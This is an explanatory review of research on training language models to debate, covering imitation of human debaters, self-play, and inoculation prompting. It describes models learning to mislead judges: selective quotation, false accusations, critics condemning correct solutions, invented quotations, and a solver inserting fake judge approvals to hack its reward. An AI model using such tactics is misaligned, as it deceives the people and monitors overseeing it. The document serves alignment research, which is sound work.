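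One published pair of transcripts shows what an opponent can add. The question is why the story's hero, a Russian spy called Pashkov, sells weapons to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The quotation was genuine, but Pashkov was deceiving the Cubans. The same debater dismissed a stolen ambulance as irrelevant, although it was part of Pashkov's plan.

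After one round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov had left the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to incriminate them, and the judge's final probability for the right answer was 99%.

In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the same quotation to defend the same wrong answer. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but described them as Pashkov's partners, and never revealed that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge ended with 60% confidence in the wrong answer. The researchers picked this example because it was instructive, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

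The researchers also analysed the consultancies and debates in which the judge reached the wrong verdict. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% of these debates and superficial behaviour, a separate category, in 13%. Omissions seem to have contributed to more mistakes than persuasive style did, though there were only about two dozen mistaken debates and one debate could fall into several categories.

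The judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies as heavily as possible. This gives a dishonest debater a reason to mislead with genuine quotations instead of false statements. A model that imitated such a debater might say little that a fact-checker could mark as false.

### What the model imitated

Arnesen and colleagues built their debater from a version of Llama 3 8B that could read a whole story at once. They fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of these (about 22%), in 97 of the debates from 2023. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 2,010, in 335 debates that Khan, Hughes and colleagues collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Arnesen's team also mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions with answers so that the model wouldn't forget how to follow instructions,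 which lowered the human debaters' share of the training set to 13%.

About half of the speeches defended a wrong answer. The researchers chose the human debates at random, without favouring winners, but each GPT-4 speech was the one a judge model had picked as the best of 32 versions. This selection would have made any tactic that persuaded the judge model more common in the GPT-4 speeches, whether or not it was honest. Adding them therefore didn't dilute the human tactics with neutral text.

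An earlier progress report, samarnesen's *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), describes single-speech debates between models built on Llama 2 and Mixtral, two older open models. Before any fine-tuning, the models seemed to take on the character of a high-school class debater when asked to debate. They opened with "Good morning, judge" and often ran out of space before reaching the main argument. This habit must have come from their earlier training. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4's prompt told it not to waste words trying to sound like a formal debater.

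Fine-tuning on just 102 human transcripts made the models briefer, more combative, and better at using evidence. They also began to use slang, apparently from the transcripts, in which one debater calls a story "confusing af". Adding GPT-4's debates made the slang less common.

The team also used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the models' speeches. It proposed differences between two sets of speeches, and the researchers checked whether it could use each difference to tell which set an unlabelled speech came from. Models that had also learned from GPT-4's debates had a more neutral tone than models that had learned only from people. This is the closest the project came to measuring inheritance, and it shows that a model can pick up a manner of speaking from a small number of debates. It doesn't show whether the models also picked up evasion or selective quotation.

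One result bears on whether the later model learned a general readiness to defend wrong answers. After the supervised stage, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which of the two answers it would like to defend. It chose the right one 66% of the time, so fine-tuning on debates split evenly between right and wrong answers hadn't left it choosing at random. The paper doesn't report how often the original model would have chosen correctly, so fine-tuning could still have made it choose the right answer less often.

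### How the training to win worked

The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, subject to a KL penalty.

The pairs came from self-play. In each practice debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening speech. The debate then split in two, and in each branch the same side wrote two versions of its second speech. This produced four complete debates for the judge to assess. The score for a second speech was the judge's final confidence in that side, and the score for an opening speech was the average over the two debates that followed it. Each practice debate gave three pairs, one of opening speeches and two of second speeches. With 1,252 questions and both sides taking a turn, one round of training added 7,512 pairs.

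Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the training never directly rewarded the model for defending the correct one. It rewarded the speech that argued for the answer more convincingly, even when the answer was wrong.

Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one response beat the other. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If speeches y₀ and y₁ earned rewards r₀ and r₁, the training aimed for the preference

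P(y₀ over y₁) = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and γ was set to 7. If the judge's confidence was 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target was σ(1.4), or about 80%. The model's own preference was

σ(β[log(π(y₀) / π₀(y₀)) − log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁))]),

where π₀ was again the starting policy and the penalty β was 0.5. Training pulled the two preferences together. A further small term raised the probability of the better speech.

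Ignoring that small term, the two preferences match when

new odds of y₀ against y₁ = old odds × exp((γ / β) × (r₀ − r₁)).

This has the same form as the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with β / γ, about 0.07, as the effective penalty strength. Suppose a tactic initially appears in 5% of speeches and always raises the judge's confidence by 15 percentage points. If training reached its optimum, the tactic would appear in about 30% of speeches. In theory, then, the starting habits could still matter under these settings, and the judge's preferences could change them considerably.

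The team trained in two rounds. The second round used the pairs from both rounds but started again from the supervised model instead of the model the first round produced. The final debater was therefore only one stage of training away from the model that had imitated people and GPT-4.

samarnesen explains one reason why the team fine-tuned its GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts. The original model was easy to exploit, since a debater on the wrong side could begin and end a speech by flatly restating its answer as the correct one, or could finish by imitating the format in which the judge announced a winner. Either trick raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points, and neither worked on the fine-tuned judge. No human debater in the 2023 experiments would have had a reason to copy a judge's output format, so a model trained against the original judge could have learned a misleading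 tactic that had nothing to do with imitation.

Human debates could also influence the debater through the judge, which was fine-tuned on people's verdicts in the 2023 debates and those collected by Khan and colleagues. Roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong. If a misleading tactic had worked on the human judges, the model judge might have rewarded it even if the debater rarely used it at first.

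### Did the model get better at winning, and the judge at judging?

Arnesen and colleagues tested the models on 433 questions, in debates where each side gave two speeches. They held a tournament between versions saved at different points in training and used the results to estimate how often each would beat an average version in the tournament. They estimated that the supervised model would win 31% of the time and the fully trained model 67%. When these two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates.

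Judges were more accurate by 4 percentage points when they judged debates by the model after self-play training than when they judged debates by the supervised model. The increase was small but very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶), and the self-play training hadn't used the correct answers. Accuracy rose whether or not the supervised model had picked the right answer. If the model was becoming more misleading, that effect was too small to cancel out whatever was helping the judge.

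The researchers also trained consultants, starting from a similar mixture of human and GPT-4 transcripts. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 52% of the time (the paper also gives this figure as 50%). Accuracy did not clearly improve.

The team used these consultants for tougher comparisons with debate. They either averaged the judge's separate assessments of a consultant for each answer or showed the judge both consultants' speeches together. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 72% with the averaged assessments, 75% with both sets of speeches and 77% with debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Only the remaining two percentage points could have come from debaters answering each other or from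 having trained against an opponent.

### More quotation, but little sign of useful refutation

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. The human debaters had also quoted heavily, so the model may have inherited a habit that the judge's rewards then strengthened. But the judge could see which quotations were genuine, which created an incentive to quote whether or not the model had inherited the habit.

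More quotation isn't always better evidence. In one published debate, the question is whether a man wants to marry his girlfriend forever or only live with her for a while. As evidence of the man's commitment to marriage, the trained debater quotes a long passage in which the man loses his temper and kicks a broken elevator door. The earlier models in the progress report had a similar weakness. When given only a debater's quotations, GPT-4-Turbo identified the answer they were meant to support just 59% to 72% of the time.

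In the published transcripts, the original Llama model, the supervised model and the trained model debate the same two questions. The original model greets the judge, numbers its points and quotes nothing. The supervised model drops the greetings, quotes the story and accuses its opponent of failing to address things. It also gets stuck repeating the same few sentences. The trained model quotes at greater length but still repeats itself.

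The trained model also makes false accusations. In the debate about the girlfriend, it says its opponent's quotation isn't in the story, although the software has marked the quotation as genuine. It then offers a correction with identical wording. In the other debate, its opening speech says the opponent's argument fails to address a key event, though it couldn't yet have seen that argument. The supervised model makes a similar complaint in its own opening speech on that question. The original model also describes arguments it can't have seen, but doesn't complain that they fail to address anything.

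The model seems to have picked up this habit during the supervised stage and kept it through training to win. But two questions are far too few to establish that, and the formal wording sounds more like GPT-4 than like the students. The prompt's instruction to criticise the opponent even in the opening speech may also have encouraged the habit.

Training against an opponent should discourage false accusations if the opponent corrects them and the judge notices the corrections. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the judge did. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two. Either the debaters' refutations were poor or the judge didn't benefit from them.

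If corrections don't affect the verdict, self-play can't remove false accusations through correction. The judge might still favour a speech with good quotations over one that only complains, so self-play could discourage a misleading habit even if no one exposes it.

### What consultants learned from the same kind of start

The consultants changed in a different direction. The fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer words than the supervised one, a trend the researchers describe as barely significant. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted had already appeared in its first.

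Part of the drop in quotations may have been a change in format. In one published transcript, the trained consultant puts the story's words in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that would have shown the judge they were genuine. If the researchers counted only tagged quotations, they would have missed these. In another transcript, the consultant uses the tags but attributes the same sentence to two characters. The software confirmed that the words were in the story, but not who had said them.

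The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they hadn't fine-tuned as a judge. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they learned worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

The debaters and consultants both started from a mixture of human and GPT-4 speeches, 22% human for the debaters and 18% for the consultants. Their use of quotations then moved in opposite directions, so the game they trained on seems to have mattered a great deal. An opponent may have helped even without refuting claims effectively, since a claim without quotations looks weaker beside an opposing speech full of them. The comparison is imperfect because the consultants had imitated consultancy transcripts, in which nobody argues the other side.

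### What the experiment left unmeasured

To measure what the model inherited from human debaters, the researchers would have needed to train a second debater on GPT-4's speeches alone, give it the same training to win, and count the evasions, false accusations and misleading quotations in both models' speeches. Some human influence would still have remained, because the judge had been trained on human verdicts and GPT-4, presumably, on a lot of human argument.

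The model was also small, and every question was about a short story. A debater could often settle such a question by finding the right passage, so quoting helped more than it would on a question about physics or policy. The debaters could not choose their side. Only models judged the trained debater, so the four-point gain may not carry over to human judges.

Before this work, Ansh Radhakrishnan had used reinforcement learning in 2023 to train Anthropic's Claude to debate in single speeches, but hadn't found a significant gain in judge accuracy. Later studies have reused parts of the New York design. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate and consultancy again, with human judges and AI advisers, and found debate 4% to 10% ahead on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal turned to code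 and logic, and report that debate beat the alternatives once the judge was capable enough. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments trained models to win debates, but apparently without first training them on human debates. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full sequence of training on human transcripts and then through self-play.

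## Have recent debate-training runs made misleading tactics more or less common?

Two experiments from 2026 trained models through debate on competition mathematics. In both, the critic learned to attack solutions whether or not they were wrong. In one experiment, these attacks fooled the judge more and more often. In the other, at Google DeepMind, the judge resisted them much better, and the model that wrote the solutions used fewer tricks than when it was trained without a critic. So debate training made misleading tactics more common in critics, but it could also make them less common in the answers that critics attack.

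Neither experiment began with a model fine-tuned on human debates, so whatever the critics knew about human argument came from pretraining or general fine-tuning. The results can't show what happens to habits copied from tournaments, but they show that a developer who doesn't fine-tune on human debates can still end up with a misleading debater.

### A critic that condemned correct solutions

The researchers who distinguished initialisation from core dynamics ran the first experiment. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and the judge decided whether to accept it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again. The critic spoke last in both versions and was rewarded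 whenever the judge rejected the solution.

For comparison, the researchers also trained proposers without a critic. Some earned their reward by convincing the judge, which the researchers expected to work worst, and others earned it from an answer checker, which they expected to work best. With the Llama judge, every method made solutions to new questions more accurate, and both versions of debate fell between these two methods.

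Meanwhile, in the longer version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it inadequate. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then denounce it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

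This reversal resembles the sandbagging that policy debate judges know to ignore, but the Llama judge was swayed by it.

A stronger judge slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. When the Qwen model judged its own debates, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start of training, but it still began to reject more correct solutions as training continued. With this judge, the different training methods produced similar accuracy.

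The researchers present these runs as an illustration. They used a single random seed and had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer that argued alone.

### How can solutions improve while verdicts get worse?

Training can improve a proposer even if many verdicts are wrong, as long as correct solutions win more often than incorrect ones. In the Qwen experiment, the proposer wrote eight solutions to each question, and training compared each solution's reward with the average of the eight:

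advantage = reward − average reward for the same question.

Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, so 75% of its verdicts are right. The average reward is 0.65, and correct solutions earn an average of 0.25 more than that. After the critic becomes harsher, the judge accepts only 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Now 67.5% of its verdicts are right, but correct solutions still earn 0.175 more than the overall average. In this invented example, the critic misleads the judge more often, but the proposer can still learn mathematics. The learning signal would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

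### What changed when DeepMind added a critic?

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model they trained started slightly below that level and soon surpassed the judge.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
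|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| A program that checked the final answer | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)). The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

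The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, even as the model's reward kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't rely on stopping training at that point.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

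MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose a judge sees 100 solutions and accepts 74 of the 75 correct ones and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 77%, but its MCC is only 0.24 because it accepts nearly everything. In DeepMind's runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

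The model trained without a critic developed a tactic it would not have learned from human debaters. It added comments to its solutions that approved its own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also wrote in an authoritative tone and claimed that some problems were flawed.

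One published example asks in how many orders a secretary could type the letters that remain after lunch. The solution gives 128 and adds remarks in which "Bob" finds no flaws and "Judge" praises the logic. It assumes the secretary always types letter 9, the last to arrive, first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. The real judge accepted 128. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

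With a critic, the model's solutions late in training didn't show the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or why the judge stays reliable.

### The critic learned tactics of its own

Bob, the critic in the DeepMind experiment, often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps that Alice's solution skipped or didn't justify, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

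The researchers tried two prompts for Bob. One described Bob as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. The other instructed it to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts, because confirming a correct solution lost it votes. Training thus removed a difference in the starting point, but that difference was only in the prompt.

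In one published debate, Bob correctly objects that Alice's minimum depends on a value that can't occur. In another, Bob accuses a correct solution of mishandling a special case, and the judge works through the algebra and rejects the complaint. In both debates, Bob tells the judge it has found the "single, outcome-changing error". Both versions of Bob's prompt contained those words, so a debater can pick up a stock phrase from its instructions as well as from human speeches.

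Word limits seem to have been essential. In early trials without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for going over. With 150 words, Bob wrote more aggressively and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without restrictions like these. However, the limits may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error.

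Bluffing increased when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Alice's solutions became almost as accurate as they were under the stronger judge without a reply. But Alice also came to use the replies for persuasion tactics, filling them with capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob.

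Keeping only Alice's solutions doesn't remove everything Bob learned, because the same model played both roles. The quality of the solutions suggests that the model used Bob's style mostly in Bob's speeches. But the experiment didn't test how the model argued with people outside the debate.

Kenton and colleagues also found that a model's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new questions more easily than its skill at mathematics. When they used only a fifth of the training questions, the model trained with an answer checker did much worse on new questions than on those it had practised. For the model trained to convince the judge, this gap widened only slightly. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the idea that a model learns a debater's style faster than the substance, although the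 evidence comes from reinforcement learning, not imitation.

The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which a tactic disappears and later returns. They checked by pairing versions of Alice and Bob saved at different points in training. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob somewhat earlier. But the researchers compared only versions from nearby points, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

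### Why did the judge hold up in only one experiment?

The experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The table lists the differences most likely to matter.

| | Qwen experiment | DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
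| Length limit | 768 tokens per speech, or several hundred words | 50, 100 or 150 words per critique |
| Critic's speeches | One or two | One |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, except in debates where Alice could reply |
| Effect on the judge | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for longer than without a critic |

How often an honest critic can win depends on how hard the problems are. If 90% of solutions are correct and the judge makes no mistakes, the critic can win only 10% of debates, so most of its potential gain comes from misleading the judge about correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had already mastered most of its problems, and that this probably led the researchers to weaken it by restricting its private reasoning. But about three quarters of DeepMind's solutions were correct at the peak, so its critic also had plenty of incentive to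 attack correct solutions.

The judge clearly matters, since weakening it in the DeepMind experiment led to more bluffing. But the Qwen judge was almost perfect at first and still got worse, so high accuracy on ordinary debates doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist a critic trained to change its mind. DeepMind's judge was also warned in its prompt that Bob had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. The warning may have helped, but the researchers didn't report a test without it.

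Word limits have the most direct support as an explanation. In DeepMind's early trials without them, the critic learned to win regardless of the solution, much as the Qwen critic did. That critic had a word limit, but it was several times looser than the one DeepMind later used.

The Qwen researchers mainly blame two features of their game: the critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and the critic spoke last. DeepMind's main set-up shared both features, so they can't be enough to make the judge fail, though they may make failure more likely. Unlike DeepMind's critic, the Qwen critic could also speak twice in the longer version, which allowed it to praise a solution first and condemn it later.

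Training methods could have contributed too. DeepMind cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable, and it did four debate runs with different limits and prompts. The Qwen result might have been different with slower training or another random seed.

### Did more persuasive debaters help judges before?

Earlier experiments were more encouraging, but their games left debaters fewer ways to mislead. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used the same kind of short-story debate as the New York University team, but didn't train the debaters. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of a speech and let another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Sometimes a model also criticised a speech so the debater could improve it.

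They gave each of 20 debaters one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If one debater is rated E points above another, its predicted chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−E/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the right answer, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were also more accurate when they judged debates between more persuasive models. With highly persuasive debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no help.

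By contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* cautions that the model judge in consultancy sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always did so would be right half the time, because half the consultants defended wrong answers. Debate kept its advantage when Arnesen and colleagues later used a better-calibrated judge.

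An earlier study with the same lead author as the DeepMind experiment, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than previous work had suggested. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

Several features of the 2024 story debates would have limited misleading tactics. Both debaters spoke at once, so neither had the last word, and a false quotation was easy to spot. Partly because model judges favoured longer arguments, Khan and colleagues limited each one to 150 words, the same as the loosest limit in DeepMind's experiment. They also chose between speeches the model already wrote, which is a weaker form of pressure than training.

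In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, used a similar selection method in place of training, which takes more resources. For each question, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then chose the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, choosing solutions without a critic increased the win rate but reduced accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

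The critic's prompt already forbade it to concede, so selection may have had little left to change. In DeepMind's preliminary trials, using an untrained critic worked no better than using none, which suggests that the critic does need training. The two results may conflict only because selection works on one question at a time, so it can't show what happens when a model learns a trick that works on the judge across all questions. DeepMind's results with fewer training questions suggest that such tricks spread easily.

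In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an untrained critic could agree with a solution if it found nothing wrong. This helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairings accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The Qwen judge, however, rejected more and more correct answers as its critic trained. The critics in this study were neither prompted to attack everything nor rewarded for doing so.

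### Can debate training override a bad start?

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this by telling models to behave badly and then training them in the usual way. They told Alice to solve the problem in private, plant a subtle mistake that changed the final answer, and present the wrong solution as if it were sincere. They told Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict by any means, including lies, which meant defending Alice's wrong solutions and inventing flaws in her correct ones. They kept the judge's instructions and the rewards the same.

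| Judge | Critic | Who was told to mislead | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Alice | Accuracy recovered, but the judge was easier to hack than with a critic |
| Standard | Ordinary Bob | Alice | Accuracy recovered and the judge held up better |
| Weakened | None | Alice | Accuracy rose, then the model began to hack the judge |
| Weakened | Ordinary Bob | Alice | Accuracy recovered, with benefits similar to those under the standard judge |
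| Weakened | Misleading Bob | Alice and Bob | Accuracy recovered, but the judge became less reliable |

At first, Alice followed the instructions clumsily. Some solutions ended with an answer unrelated to the working. In one published example, Alice tests several cases, finds that none works, and gives 1024 as the answer anyway. Some solutions even mentioned that Alice was supposed to be wrong. Later in training, Alice ignored the instructions and just solved the problems. Its solutions looked no different from those of a model that had never received the instructions, and peak accuracy in each set-up was similar to that of ordinary training.

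The researchers suggest that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. That would explain why accuracy also rose without a critic. In those runs, the judge's reward alone made Alice abandon the instructions after about a fifth of the training. Debate added protection against the judge hacking that came afterwards.

Training was less successful at correcting Bob. At the start, the misleading Bob was vague and pedantic, and often missed or accepted obvious errors. Later, it invented arithmetic mistakes and bluffed frequently. The weakened judge believed many of these claims, and training didn't remove them.

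The rewards can explain why only part of Bob's bad behaviour persisted. Bob was told to defend Alice's solution when it was wrong, but earned more if the judge rejected it, so training discouraged Bob from following that instruction. When Alice was right, Bob was told to invent a flaw, which earned a reward whenever the judge believed it. The ordinary Bob, which was not told to lie, also learned to bluff against the weakened judge. On this evidence, debate training removes bad behaviour that lowers a model's reward but can preserve or create bad behaviour that raises it.

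A habit learned from human debaters might be harder to train away than the effect of a bad instruction in the prompt. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still solve problems as it normally would and only has to learn to ignore the instruction. Imitation training does change the weights, so the habit can appear without any instruction. Later training would have to weaken the habit itself, which would be easier if imitation had only masked the model's earlier way of arguing.

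The instructions also required Alice to give a wrong answer, which the judge could often detect, and Alice had no practised way of hiding the mistake. Human debaters keep using tactics that work on judges, so a model that imitates them may start with tactics that already win.

The test also measured mainly whether Alice's final answers were correct. A model could learn to give correct answers and still defend them with false accusations or misleading emphasis, as Alice did in some of its replies to Bob.

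Kenton and colleagues describe prompted misbehaviour as a relatively mild test and leave misbehaviour learned through training to future work. They cite a 2024 study in which models trained to deceive still did so after safety training.

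## How can the skill be kept without the misleading habits?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on human debates and then removed the misleading habits it copied while keeping its skill at arguing. Researchers have tested some remedies on other kinds of training data, or in debates between models that hadn't imitated people, and the other remedies are untested proposals. A developer would choose the training examples first, then decide how to label them and how combative the debater should be, and finally set the debate rules and choose the judge.

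### Which parts of a human debate are worth copying?

Training without human debate transcripts removes one source of tournament phrases and practised evasions, and a strong chat model no longer needs the transcripts to learn basic argument. But the critics at DeepMind and in the Qwen experiment learned to mislead without them, so leaving them out does little to prevent tactics that the judge rewards. It also removes a starting style that people can follow.

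A developer could instead keep only the speeches that defend the right answer. In the New York University data, this would cut the 564 human speeches to roughly 280. The model would no longer practise defending answers that the speaker knew were wrong, but it could still learn evasion from debaters who were right. Checking individual claims wouldn't catch a genuine quotation used misleadingly. Selecting speeches this way also requires known answers, which most tournament motions don't have.

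Another option is to train on the evidence and cross-examination but drop the speeches, which contain most of the speed, framing and stock phrases. The developer would probably have to drop the tags on evidence cards too, since they are slanted summaries. The questions in cross-examination may be better examples than the answers, which can be evasive. But the model would have few examples of a complete reply to an opponent's case. No one seems to have compared a debater trained this way with one trained on whole debates.

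A finer filter works on single words or word pieces, called tokens. One way to do this is to set w = 1 for each token the model should imitate and w = 0 for the rest, so that training raises

Σ w log π(token | everything before it).

The model still reads a misleading sentence, and can learn from the reply to it, but gets no practice in writing one.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine by filtering individual tokens out of their pretraining data. This removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents and harmed other abilities less. In their largest models, it multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by 7,000. Misleading arguments would be harder to filter than medical text, which has a recognisable vocabulary, because a misleading sentence may contain only ordinary,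 accurate words.

Developers can rewrite problematic training text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes filtering pretraining text by risk, but also rewriting harmful passages to explain why they were harmful, so that useful information wasn't lost. Developers could similarly add a note after each evasive answer in a debate transcript, explaining what it evaded. The model would then learn to recognise the tactic, which it needs to do when an opponent uses it. But someone would have to write the notes, and a model that wrote them might miss the subtler tricks.

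### Can a label confine the habit?

Labelling, which researchers call inoculation prompting, keeps every speech but adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. If ℓ is this label, imitation training raises log π(y | ℓ, m, s, h) instead of log π(y | m, s, h). The model should then produce the behaviour only when given the label, which the developer leaves out when using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

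Their next test used training data more like a set of debate transcripts, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers labelled only the Spanish answers, it reliably answered in French. A developer could similarly label only the speeches that defend wrong answers. But speeches for wrong and right answers share most of their vocabulary and structure, so they are harder to tell apart than Spanish and French.

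The label has to describe the problem. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this with a prompt saying that the code often contained subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention the errors failed. By analogy, telling a model that it is speaking for the proposition may not be enough. A better label might say that the speaker wants to win and will quote selectively.

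The test closest to debate used arguments from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five labels they tried in training, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", led to less harassment than ordinary fine-tuning with a safety instruction added only when the model was in use. Those four labels also slightly raised persuasiveness as scored by a Claude model, perhaps because Claude found politer replies more persuasive.

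This is encouraging because the model became less nasty and stayed persuasive. But the replies weren't debate transcripts, and the researchers measured harassment, not deception. The method also depends on exact wording. In an experiment on sycophancy, one label told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the label much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues recommend testing labels before fine-tuning and choosing one that already brings out the bad behaviour. In the Reddit experiment, the correlation between a label's strength in this test and its later success was 0.69. But finding a strong label may be difficult with a chat model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that labels for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused. A model trained to be honest might likewise refuse to argue deceptively.

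### When the habit comes back

A habit labelled in the training data can return when a later prompt resembles the label. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training models on data that contained a hidden Hitler persona. The models identified as Hitler 31% of the time when the data had no labels, but after training with labels, some system prompts brought out the persona nearly every time. Misaligned answers in general fell from 11% to 6% with labelling, then rose to 13% when the researchers put the label back. Results differed a lot between the two labels tested, so these figures only illustrate what can happen.

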